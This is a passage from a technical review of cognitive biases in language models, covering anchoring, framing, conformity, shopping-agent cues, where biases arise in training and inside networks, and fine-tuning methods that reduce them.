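Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences has pushed newer models past neutrality, and also points to differences in sampling and item choice. The formulas could also explain the result. Malberg and colleagues subtract treatment from control, while Kraishan subtracts control from treatment and takes *k* from their benchmark. If *k* was not adjusted for the reversed order, most of the signs would flip. Anchoring might keep its sign, because an answer that moves up toward a high anchor gets a positive score both by its distance from the anchor and by Kraishan's formula.

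This is a conjecture, since Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and the *k* values may have been adjusted. The data and code are public, so someone could settle this by recomputing a few items by hand. Until then, the reversal of framing is better treated as unconfirmed. The finding about reasoning is safer because it depends on the size of the shifts, not their sign.

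If some reversals are real, they matter for debiasing. A model that is biased in the opposite direction from people cannot simply be copying the error from human text, and training it to move further from typical human answers would make it worse. If it predicted people's answers from its own judgement, it would also get the direction of their errors wrong.

### Anchors in price negotiation

Takenami and colleagues reached a more favourable view of reasoning in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*. They had a seller model and a buyer model haggle over 161 listings from a bargaining dataset. The models negotiated each listing twice, once with the seller instructed to open above its target price and once without that instruction. Each deal was scored by the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price it should accept.

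In one case the buyer hoped to rent an apartment for $1,530, the seller wanted $2,550, and the scoring put the buyer's limit at $2,244. Two copies of GPT-4o settled at $2,150, for a utility of (2,244 − 2,150)/(2,244 − 1,530), or 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, they settled at $2,450, for a utility of −0.29. The anchor had cost the buyer 0.42. The average losses were similar for three of the four buyers:

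| Buyer | Average loss to the anchor | Average loss when warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ resisted the anchor better than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only when the prompt revealed the seller's tactic. This suggests that reasoning helps most when the prompt gives a reason to doubt the number. Kraishan's anchoring items gave no such warning, which may partly explain the different results. The tasks also differ because an opening price carries some information about what a seller will accept, so part of the buyer's loss may come from a reasonable guess. A stubborn bargainer can also resist a high price without judging the apartment's value any better.

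### Framing in other tests

Reasoning seems to help more with framing than with anchoring. In the 45-model study, 18 percent of the reasoning model QwQ-32B's answers to framing questions were biased, compared with 40 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The difference on anchoring was only five percentage points. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested only models that answer directly, because Ge and colleagues had found in 2026 that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

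The six models that answered directly could read a limited number of cards with more information before choosing, but this rarely removed the effect. Across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the gap between the two wordings fell within the study's ten-point threshold in two, the wording still swayed choices in ten, and the results were inconclusive in six. For two models, the gap stayed between 28 and 66 points.

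Changing how the numbers are presented worked better. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that gain or loss wording changed the advice of seven models in 32.4 percent of 6,644 cases. Of these changes, 98 percent involved the answer "uncertain", typically "uncertain" after the gain wording and "no" after the loss wording, so few were outright reversals. Restating the probabilities in one standard form cut the rate of changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were always indifferent between equivalent options when the problem came in purely mathematical form. Both models could therefore compute expected values, so their errors on the worded versions had another cause.

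The largest framing effect comes from a voting dilemma. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) told 82 models that every living person must choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, but people who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One version began by saying that A is safe for the chooser and B is dangerous. The other described what happens to everyone if the majority chooses A and if the majority chooses B. The models chose B 4.3 percent of the time in the first version and 68.8 percent in the second, although the rules differ only in an exact tie.

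Wang and Zhang call this a severe vulnerability. But the right vote for someone who cares about others depends on how everyone else will vote, and they are presumably reading the same words. If the second wording draws more people to B, voting B becomes safer and more useful. A model could change its vote because the wording swayed it, or because it correctly predicted that the wording would sway people. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it includes no human results to show whether the prediction would be correct.

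### Stated majorities

Models conform less than people in tests with a clearly correct answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine sets, including a text version of Asch's lines, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 percent of cases. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a human rate of 32 percent from a 1990 experiment. Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8 percent of cases, but no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the average to 6.7 percent.

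The models' pattern of conformity also differed from people's. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer greatly reduced conformity, but an ally from the same group as the majority barely changed the models' conformity. Arbitrary colour labels did affect the models. Their conformity was 16.4 percent when the wrong majority shared their colour group and 4.2 percent when it belonged to the other group. A shared label raised people's conformity far more than it raised the models'. These group effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

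*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose between its most frequent word and an alternative, first without seeing any other answers and then after reading that all the other participants had picked the alternative.

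If the model itself had sometimes written the other word, one participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. A word with a very different meaning gained nothing.

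So even the newest models readily follow a majority, at least when they don't strongly favor an answer. Anchoring seems to work similarly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence are easily anchored even when they are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist anchoring. Giving more weight to others' answers when unsure is often sensible, and several of the sentences have more than one good completion. But a 49-point shift toward participants about whom the model has no information is harder to defend. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also warn that a group of agents could lead a model far from its own answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

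### Shopping agents

Models that shop for people constantly encounter social proof in the form of ratings, badges and "best seller" labels. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on choices between pairs of products in a simulated online shop, with a line of text added to one product in each pair. Some lines appealed to popularity, such as "This product is a best seller!", and others to experts, scarcity or a special offer. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

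| Chooser | Added line, in percentage points | Added line, equal ratings and prices | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | not tested | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 | 64.7 |

Each number is how much a feature raised a product's chance of being chosen. Most models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's but much more, especially when the products did not otherwise differ. Predicting human shoppers' choices from GPT-4o's own would overestimate the effect of the added lines about threefold. However, the human sample was small, and only the added lines had a statistically significant effect on people's choices.

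Many of these reactions are not errors. A higher rating is some evidence of quality, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the effect of the added lines almost vanished, so the models could give a cue less weight when they had a reason to.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, separated the cues more cleanly by randomly assigning badges, prices, ratings and positions to eight products on a page. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised the rate to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. The models evidently distinguished endorsements from advertisements, as a careful shopper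 might.

The models' preference for certain positions on the page is harder to justify. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the models to ignore position did not help much. Allouah and colleagues found similar preferences when the models received a plain list instead of a picture of the page. The exact figures are unlikely to hold for later models, since these are 2025 models and a routine update reversed one model's preference from the bottom row to the top.

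### What the scores cannot show

A model's final choices can stay the same while the probabilities it assigns to the options change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a decision model called Jev a choice between a certain and a risky option. In an edited version of the problem, all 1,000 answers favoured the certain option whatever the wording, so counting choices would show no framing effect. But the loss wording lowered the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points, the opposite of the shift seen in people. If the gamble had been slightly more attractive, this shift might have changed some of Jev's choices.

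A benchmark score also depends on the experimenter's decisions, and each score comes from one set of them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test by combining nine models with different questions, system prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers. The aim was to show that defensible choices can lead to different conclusions about whether models anchor at all.

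Even a perfect measure of a model's susceptibility to bias would not show how well it models people. A model that adds 16 percentage points to a marketing budget after reading an arbitrary number may or may not be able to predict how much that number would sway human managers, and the same is true of a model that ignores it.

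## Where the bias sits: training stages and model internals

If a model picks up its biases during pretraining, they come from the same text it used to learn how people behave, and removing them might damage that knowledge. If post-training adds them, developers could change only that stage. Early evidence seemed to support both explanations.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model has to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct one is 59. The team used 150 puzzles of this kind, all new variants of well-known ones, and gave the same puzzles to 455 people:

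| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because most of their answers made no sense. Larger models gave it more often than people did, while ChatGPT almost never did. Written-out reasoning explains only part of the improvement, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right when told to give the shortest possible answer. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the newer models could have had better training on human feedback or seen many similar puzzles, but OpenAI had published too little for them to tell. Familiarity can have a large effect. Two solved examples in the prompt raised text-davinci-003 from 2 to 92 percent correct on one type of puzzle.

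*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares base models with post-trained versions on three biases, including the certainty effect, which is people's extra liking for a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The treatment only multiplies both chances by four, so someone who follows expected utility theory picks the same prize both times, but many people switch to the sure $3,000.

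The bias score is the rise in the share of answers that choose the $3,000. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003, which had more post-training. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning). Belief bias, the habit of judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, also rose. The score for Google's T5 model on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50.

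Much of the conflict disappears because text-davinci-003 is in both studies, as the biased "before" model for Hagendorff and colleagues and the biased "after" model for Itzhak and colleagues. Both sets of results could therefore fit a single sequence, in which early post-training brought out human-like errors and later training removed some of them. GPT-4's results fit this only in part. When the prompt included one example question, its certainty effect was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003. But GPT-4 was more prone to one form of the decoy effect, scoring 0.38 compared with 0.00 for text-davinci-003. In this form, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of two rivals makes people favour that rival.

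The low scores of the base models are also weaker evidence than they look. Itzhak and colleagues read the post-trained models' answers from their text, but had to infer the base models' answers from the probability of each option, because base models often replied with more questions. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content, and a model that ignores the options cannot show a bias about them. Base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the instruction-tuned version, when it was first shown a few unrelated questions in the expected format. The other base models stayed low, and the study did not determine where the biases come from.

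### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this directly with a method they call cross-tuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the dataset that developers had used to post-train each one. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as instructions and answers. After each model was trained on its own dataset, some of their biases had opposite signs. On valid arguments, for instance, T5's belief bias was 0.50 and OLMo's was −0.32.

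The researchers then trained each base model on each dataset separately. If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases, 30 of them from the Malberg collection.

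Chance alone made a considerable difference. The three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, although only the seed differed. An experiment that trains one model once can therefore mistake luck for an effect of the training data. The results for the three biases introduced at the start, with the range over the three seeds in brackets, were:

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
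|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Anchoring | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.29) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Bandwagon | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.23) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.31) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.05) |

The framing effect varied with the base model. Every OLMo run scored higher on it than every T5 run, whichever dataset the models were trained on. OLMo also had a higher average for anchoring, but the two models' ranges overlapped. The bandwagon effect showed no clear pattern.

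To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked which models lie close together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a single model, it is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance to those in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they hardly differ. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, not much above the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that was free to look for the best two groups also reached 0.104.

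The base model matters more than the instruction data, but neither explains much. Models with different bases were on average only 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario, the gap narrowed to 0.066 against 0.034. Grouping by base model and grouping by instruction data both did significantly better than shuffled labels, so the instruction data evidently has some effect too.

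The team's training method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computing power, they used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which could leave more of the base model's behaviour in place than full training would. The original, fully trained models scored 0.35 (OLMo) and 0.44 (T5) for framing, without the large gap seen in the table. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text. Only pretraining the same network from scratch on different text would show whether the text itself is the source, and the team lacked the resources to do that.

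A second comparison avoids the LoRA problem by using six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Three were built on Llama 2 and three on Mistral. The base model again mattered more, with a silhouette score of 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the split by base model would score highest by chance one time in ten.

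### Probing and steering

Other researchers look for biases inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of prompt using only these numbers. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the difference, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

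*CogBias* applied probes to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which both have 80 layers. In the first attempt, one set of prompts contained a bias trigger, and the other added an opening instruction to think carefully and stick to the facts. The probes learned to detect the instruction, so they were more than 99 percent accurate even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text.

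In the second design, both sets of prompts included a paragraph of guidance, matched in length. For the bias toward memorable events, both versions said that some events are easier to recall because they are vivid or recent. One version added that such events often feel more frequent than they are, while the other added that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to frequency. Probes could still distinguish the two sets of prompts with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent, which the paper presents as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

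A probe may still be detecting the instruction rather than the bias, because both versions of the prompt state the mental shortcut outright and differ in fixed sentences that recur in every pair. Matching the length of the sentences does not prevent this. For three of the four families of bias, accuracy was close to perfect across most layers, much as in the first design. It would be more convincing to train a probe on these prompts and then test it on plain anchoring questions that give no guidance, with and without the anchor.

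*CogBias* also tried to reduce the biases by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The researchers averaged the activations for each of the two sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a vector **v** that points toward the biased condition. At a chosen layer, they then replaced the activations **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − α**v**,

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent.

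The control experiments make this result hard to interpret. At a strength of 1.5, random vectors of the same length reduced bias about as much as the learned ones. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random vectors did slightly better in three. *CogBias* reports a small average advantage for the learned vectors but acknowledges that any large enough disturbance lowers the bias scores. This is a serious problem for a test of judgement biases that counts an answer as biased when it differs from the control answer, because a model too disrupted to take in the question could always pick the same option and be scored as completely unbiased.

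Steering also damaged other abilities. On 25 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, Qwen lost an average of 19.0 percentage points when steered against judgement biases, and 10.8 points when steered against biases in how it processes information. Llama lost less than one point on average, but it was steered at a strength of only 0.1, which lowered its bias by 5 to 9 percent. The larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, and the benchmark results do not show how much ability Llama would keep at those strengths.

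Prompting was no more reliable. Asking models to be objective or to ignore the order of the options reduced some biases, such as the tendency to pick the first option in a list, which models had done in 78 percent of cases when chance would give 37 percent. But on judgement tasks, the share of answers that matched the control answer fell by 4.4 percentage points overall. It rose by 6.6 points for framing but fell by 13.4 for the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how everything else is judged. If one general instruction reduces some biases and worsens others, the biases probably don't share a single cause.

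### Heads that carry a cue to the answer

Another method is to change one small part of the network and see whether the answer changes. The parts here are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the token the model is processing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 of them.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied cases where a cue makes a model switch from the correct answer to a wrong one on a multiple-choice question. They used four types of cue: a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. They ran each question with and without the cue, then reran the cued version after replacing the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the run without the cue.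 If the model returns to the correct answer, those heads were carrying the cue's influence.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the output of just eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches, while replacing eight random heads never reversed more than 8 percent. The four types of cue mostly depended on the same heads. In two models, heads chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switches it caused. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

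Gupta and colleagues sort these heads into readers and writers. Readers attend mainly to the letter of the option that the cue suggests. Writers attend mostly to other tokens, but resetting them undoes many of the switches. Presumably, readers pick up the suggested letter and writers pass it on to the answer. They tested this path in only one small model, Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effects of randomly chosen heads.

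Several results suggest that the heads exist before post-training. The researchers took post-trained models and replaced the weights that determine what these heads attend to and pass on with those of the base model. The models followed cues about as often as before, so post-training had not stored the behaviour in those weights. Most of the base models also followed cues readily when given questions as plain text. In chat format, most could hardly answer the questions, which makes a model look immune to cues because it has no correct answers to abandon.

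This helps to explain why base models can seem unbiased. On a chat-format test, post-training appeared to make four of the six model families more likely to follow cues. When the base and post-trained versions were both tested in plain text, that increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four families, and post-training made four of the six significantly less likely to follow cues. The format may also explain some of the rise in bias reported in *Instructed to Bias*, as base Mistral's response to a few example questions suggests, although that study tested different biases.

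Post-training still affects whether the heads influence the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, and resetting the same eight heads undid 54 to 73 percent of the switches. Even without fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question produced part of the effect, but only when the prompt labelled them as user and assistant turns. A model can therefore become biased as a chatbot even if its fine-tuning data doesn't teach the bias. This fits the simulator account, in which post-training selects from behaviour the model already has.

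Later stages of training can strengthen the response to cues. The researchers compared versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 from before and after a final round of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues raised the probability of the suggested option more after this round. In one pair of versions from each family, they then ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level. Meta's post-trained Llama responded less to cues than the final version of Tulu-3, though both started from the same base model, so the post-training recipe also matters. For these cues, pretraining seems to supply the mechanism, while post-training determines when and how strongly the model uses it.

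These experiments cover multiple-choice questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, except for some of the comparisons between training stages. The heads contributed only modestly when models answered in their own words. The four cues did not include a random number, a change between gain and loss wording, or a majority opinion, so anchoring, framing and the bandwagon effect might depend on other parts of the network.

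### What removing the cue would do to predictions

Gupta and colleagues also tried weakening the model's attention to the cue, which reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Without any intervention, Gemma-2-2b chose the option suggested by a user who said "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" 71 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when there was no cue. For ordinary suggestions, cutting attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal level removed 75 percent of the wrong answers caused by incorrect suggestions and 76 percent of the accuracy gained from correct ones. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85 and 60 percent.

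The method would probably also harm human modelling, because a bias that comes from pretraining may share machinery with the model's knowledge of people. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting that someone who has just heard "I think the answer is B" will often say B. A head that carries the letter forward would help with that prediction, and the same head could later sway the model's own answer. This is only an inference, since none of these studies asked a model what people would choose, so none tests whether its own judgement and its predictions of others depend on the same heads.

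Researchers could test this by resetting the eight heads that Gupta and colleagues found. If the agent account is right, the reset should change both the model's own answer and its prediction of what a typical student would choose after hearing the suggestion.

A model that cannot read the number on a random-number generator cannot predict how that number will affect a buyer who has seen it. To preserve the model's ability to model people, an intervention therefore has to let the model read the cue and block only the cue's effect on the model's own answer. Switching off writer heads is the obvious intervention to try, but it could disrupt other information the model needs, because in Gemma-2-2b these heads carried more than the cue.

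## Debiasing by training toward correct answers

Developers can reduce a bias without knowing which parts of the network carry it. They collect questions where the bias leads to a wrong answer and train the model to give the right one. In several recent studies the improvement carried over to new questions, although the training can also introduce a new error.

### Overreaction in forecasts

People who forecast a series of numbers often give too much weight to its latest movements, which economists call extrapolation bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to train this bias out of Qwen3-32B. They put the model in the place of the human participants in an experiment that Afrouzi and co-authors published in 2023. The model read 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two. Each series follows the rule

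*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 20, and ρ, the persistence, is the share of each value that carries over into the next. If ρ is 0, the series has no pattern and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value.

Each round reveals one more value, so the model forecasts every value twice, first from two steps away and then from one. Gao and colleagues estimate the regression

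forecast error = *a* + *b* × forecast revision,

where the revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the error is the true value minus the later forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 0 from a patternless series, then sees a 30 and raises the forecast to 12. The next value is still 0 on average, so the average error is −12. Upward revisions followed by negative errors make *b* negative, which is the sign of overreaction. If a forecaster uses each new value correctly, the revisions don't predict the errors, and *b* is 0.

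Before training, the model overreacted more to patternless series (*b* was −0.456) than to series with a persistence of 1 (−0.260). People also overreact most when a series has the least pattern. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor did not help (*b* was −0.472 for patternless series). A paragraph that described extrapolation bias and warned against it helped with the more persistent series, but only moved *b* to −0.438 for patternless ones.

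Gao and colleagues then used LoRA to train the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a history with the best possible forecast. On new series, *b* was −0.073 when there was no pattern and statistically indistinguishable from zero at every level of persistence.

But *b* is an imperfect measure of how much a model overreacts. The forecaster in the example gets a *b* of −1 whether the forecast moves to 12 or only to 1, because the average error is equal and opposite to the revision either way. Noise in the earlier forecast also pulls *b* toward zero, since it affects the revision but not the error. The trained model's earlier forecasts were noisy. For patternless series they averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1, when the right answer was always 0.

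The spread of the one-step forecasts is a more direct check, and it confirms a large improvement. The last column here follows from the equation for the series:

| Persistence | *b* before | *b* after | Standard deviation of forecasts before | After | Of the best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |

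Before training, the model's forecasts varied about as much as the series did, which is what would happen if it mostly repeated the latest value. After training, their spread was close to correct when persistence was high and only slightly too wide when it was low. The same model handled every level of persistence, so it must have learned to infer from the numbers how much of a movement would last. But the test series came from the same six processes as the training series, so the model might do worse on other kinds of data.

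### Stock returns

The stock-market version of the experiment is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues gave the model a company's returns for the past 12 months, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. They trained it on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, and tested it on 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024. The regression is now

forecast = company effect + month effect + β₀ × last month's return + β₁ × the return the month before + …,

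and so on back through the 12 months. Before training, β₀ was 0.394, so if one stock's return last month was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its forecast was 3.9 points higher. After training, β₀ was −0.120, and the forecast was 1.2 points lower. The same regression on the returns that really followed gives the standard for comparison:

| | Model before training | Model after training | Actual returns |
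|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on last month's return | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| Weight on the month before | 0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
| Weight two months before | 0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

An unbiased forecaster would match the last column, where the weights are slightly negative because stocks that had just risen tended to fall back a little. The trained model comes much closer to these weights than the original did, but its forecasts imply two and a half times the reversal that occurred. Its weight on last month's return, −0.120, lies outside the 95 percent confidence interval for the actual weight, which runs from about −0.10 to 0.00. The average forecast was correct before training but far too high afterward, at 2.9 percent a month. That compounds to about 41 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for the actual average.

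Gao and colleagues regard the negative weights as a correction, because the model has learned that recent winners tend to reverse. The trained model does forecast slightly better. The stocks it rates highly go on to do a little better than the others, whereas those the original model rated highly did a little worse. But besides removing a bias, training taught the model a pattern, presumably from the 2001 to 2011 returns, that was weaker in the test period. Researchers could test how rigid the new habit is by giving the model an artificial series in which movements persist. If it still predicted a reversal, training would have replaced one fixed habit with another.

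The training answers may explain why the two experiments turned out differently. For the artificial series, Gao and colleagues could calculate the best possible forecast. Nobody knows the best forecast for a stock, so they used the return that followed as the training answer, and that return is mostly noise. In the test period, monthly returns averaged 1.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percent.

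*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training answer on one task, using models from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, then learns which one the customer preferred. One copy of Gemma-2 9B had trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and another on the flights the customers wanted. On new customers, the first copy agreed with the ideal reasoner 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

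This measure favours the copy trained on the ideal reasoner's answers. The result still makes sense, because the evidence so far may not identify the flight a customer wants, and training on that flight then teaches the model to reproduce a choice it could only have guessed. The simulated customers always chose what suited them best, so neither copy learned anything about customers who can be swayed by a misleading offer.

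### Removing the reward for following a majority

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to counter the bandwagon effect. Its method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), starts with exam questions that have one correct and one incorrect option. A program adds a claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better", which supports the correct option in half of the examples and the incorrect one in the rest. The model writes eight answers to each question, with its reasoning, and training favours those that score above the average of the eight.

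An answer in the right format earns 0.1 points, and a correct answer earns another 1. A last term depends on the majority. If the majority is wrong, the model gains 0.5 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for following the majority. If the majority is right, the model gets nothing extra for agreeing but loses 0.3 for a wrong answer. Leaving out the format points, the totals are:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers incorrectly |
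|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Majority is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A model that always follows the majority earns 1.0 half the time and −0.5 the other half, an average of 0.25. One that always opposes it earns −0.3 or 1.5, an average of 0.60. If a model ignores the majority and is right with probability *p*, its average is

½[*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*)] + ½[1.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)] = 1.65*p* − 0.40.

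Qwen3-4B, the study's main model, answered 77 percent of the test questions correctly without any cue, which would earn it 0.87. Tossing a coin would earn 0.43, which is still more than following the majority earns.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under these rewards has to ignore the majority, but the arithmetic doesn't quite support this. A model that is right less than 61 percent of the time earns more by always opposing the majority than by ignoring it. On a single question, the model earns most by opposing the majority unless it is at least 61 percent sure that the majority is right. If only correctness counted, the majority's view would be useless, since following and opposing it would both earn 0.5. But training on correctness alone had almost no effect in the study, so much of the method's effect seems to come from the uneven bonuses and penalties.

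The test used 432 questions from subjects that did not appear in training. Wang and colleagues compared EIT with prompts that told the model to resist such influences and with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning. The percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-4B were:

| Cue in the question | Before training | Prompt | Supervised | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
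| Majority, right | 83.8 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 91.9 |
| Majority, wrong | 70.1 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Authority, right | 82.5 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Authority, wrong | 73.1 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Distraction, wrong | 45.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 85.0 |

With a misleading majority, EIT raised accuracy from 70.1 to 83.3 percent. More than half of this gain also appears on questions without a cue, so the model had partly become better at exams in general. The rest is increased resistance to the misleading majority, and this resistance is selective, as debiasing should be. A wrong majority lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and by 1.1 points afterwards, while a correct majority still raised it by about 7 points.

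The training needed a balance of right and wrong majorities. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong ones, the model learned to treat a majority's answer as a sign that the answer was wrong, instead of ignoring it. It kept its original answer more often when the majority was wrong (84.2 percent of the time, up from 63.6) but less often when the majority was right (71.2 percent, down from 90.4).

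### Does the resistance transfer?

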